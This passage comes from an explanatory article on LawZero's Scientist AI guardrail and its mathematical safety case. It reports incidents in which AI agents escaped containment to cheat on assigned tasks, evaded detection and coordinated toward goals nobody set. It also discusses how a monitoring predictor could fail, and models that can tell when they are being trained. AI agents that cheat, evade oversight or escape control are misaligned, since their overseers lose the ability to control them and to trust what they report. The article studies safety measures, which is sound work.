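Goldman names Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, as a sceptic. LeCun has said he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Bengio's argument is largely about more capable systems, so the two disagree less than it seems. Still, the project would be less urgent if LeCun were right, because LawZero would have more time to develop its method.

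The evidence has also changed since June 2025, when Bengio relied on how AI systems behaved in tests. In a blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he discussed several months of serious incidents. Agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. In an AFP interview a few days later, published in French by Boursorama as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026), he said that humanity was losing control.

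These incidents make it much harder to argue that agents need no independent oversight. They give less support to Bengio's particular remedy, which some people who share his fears doubt. He admitted to Goldman that his optimism is uncommon among researchers working on catastrophic AI risks.

### Bengio's new optimism

In Goldman's January 2026 interview, Bengio said that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem", but that over the past year his optimism had risen "by a big margin". Goldman attributes the change to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. Bengio said his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He thought this was possible within "a reasonable number of years", perhaps before misaligned systems caused terrible problems.

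Readers could do little to check this at the time because LawZero did not publish its formal argument until six months later. Bengio's confidence also applied only to the absence of hidden goals, and a guardrail needs more than that.

### What the safety case proves

LawZero announced the paper on 2 July 2026 as a new mathematical framework. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented it as backing for an AI "built to watch, judge, and block the models you're already running". The central theorem concerns the narrower question of whether the monitoring AI would itself be dangerous.

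No real predictor will match the ideal Bayesian answers exactly. The worry is that training could produce one whose errors happen to fit together, so that it rates one harmful step after another as safe. Bengio and colleagues start from a specified harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training error, and prove that

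chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The proof is short, because if the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, it is also at most C × R across all the bands. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

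The argument therefore depends entirely on R and C, which the authors acknowledge nobody can compute directly. They expect R to be tiny because a harm that is hard to bring about needs many errors of the right kind. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They note that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

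The assumption of independence is nonetheless the weakest part of the intuition, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that had learned to treat a certain kind of flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and predictors with a single flaw like this could be far more common than the calculation suggests. The paper's appendix includes a similar caveat, that the rarity "can collapse" if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely without much change in its training error. Only work on real networks can settle how often that happens.

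They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some other feature that it rewards.

The full safety argument needs several conditions, which do not all have the same support:

| Condition | Its standing in the paper |
|---|---|
| Only the ideal Bayesian answers give zero training error | Design requirement |
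| Training never rewards the effects of an answer | Design requirement, hard to verify from outside |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error | Argued for, but not established for any specific harm |
| Training does not greatly favour dangerous predictors | Assumed, with reasons |
| A guardrail using the ideal answers would keep the total risk within the limit | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

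The last condition is necessary because small risks can add up. A guardrail might correctly judge each of a thousand answers acceptable even though their combined effect is not.

The paper also argues that the predictor would be accurate, but much of this conclusion is already in its premises. The paper assumes that with enough training the system's answers approach the ideal ones on nearly all the questions it will face. It then proves that unjustified confidence becomes rare, such as when the system reports more than 95% but the ideal answer is below 90%. Every such case is a gap of more than five percentage points, which the assumption already makes rare. The ideal answer can itself be wrong if the data are missing something important.

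The safety guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the system, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. These exclusions matter for a guardrail because a clever agent could do harm where the predictor makes such errors. The earlier theoretical paper listed on Mila's profile page for Greiner also ends with open problems in building practical guardrails.

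One response is to avoid relying on the predictor alone. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 paper, treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with other, partly independent controls. If an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor would estimate the patch's likely benefits and harms before it was installed. This supporting role seems more realistic for a first version than deciding alone what a powerful agent may do.

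### Experiments and the prototype

The safety case contains no experiments. It requires training data that separate established facts from things people have claimed, but gives no finished procedure for producing such data. It suggests testing whether a trained system still distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X" when the text is reworded or in another language. It also proposes searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though a search that found none would not prove it.

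LawZero's researchers have run experiments on existing models. The safety case cites a 2026 study by Fornasiere, Bengio and four co-authors, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, as a sign that models might be able to detect when they are in training. The study provides evidence about the problem LawZero wants to solve but does not test Scientist AI.

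According to a news aggregator's summary of the launch coverage, a prototype would take 18 to 24 months, so it would be due between December 2026 and June 2027. The newspaper report behind the summary is unidentified, which makes this timetable less certain than the 18 months of funding that Bengio mentioned to Axios. Either way, LawZero was not yet late in early December 2026. On 10 November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction, though LawZero could have an unannounced early version.

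The adapted language model proposed in the February 2025 paper would probably be the quickest prototype to build. Tests of it could show whether the guardrail catches harmful actions and how many harmless ones it blocks. The July theorem would not cover this prototype, however, because the safety case calls for a predictor that does not start from a language model. Bengio and colleagues still see a use for adapted models in experiments that could show whether the new training method improves safety and reasoning.
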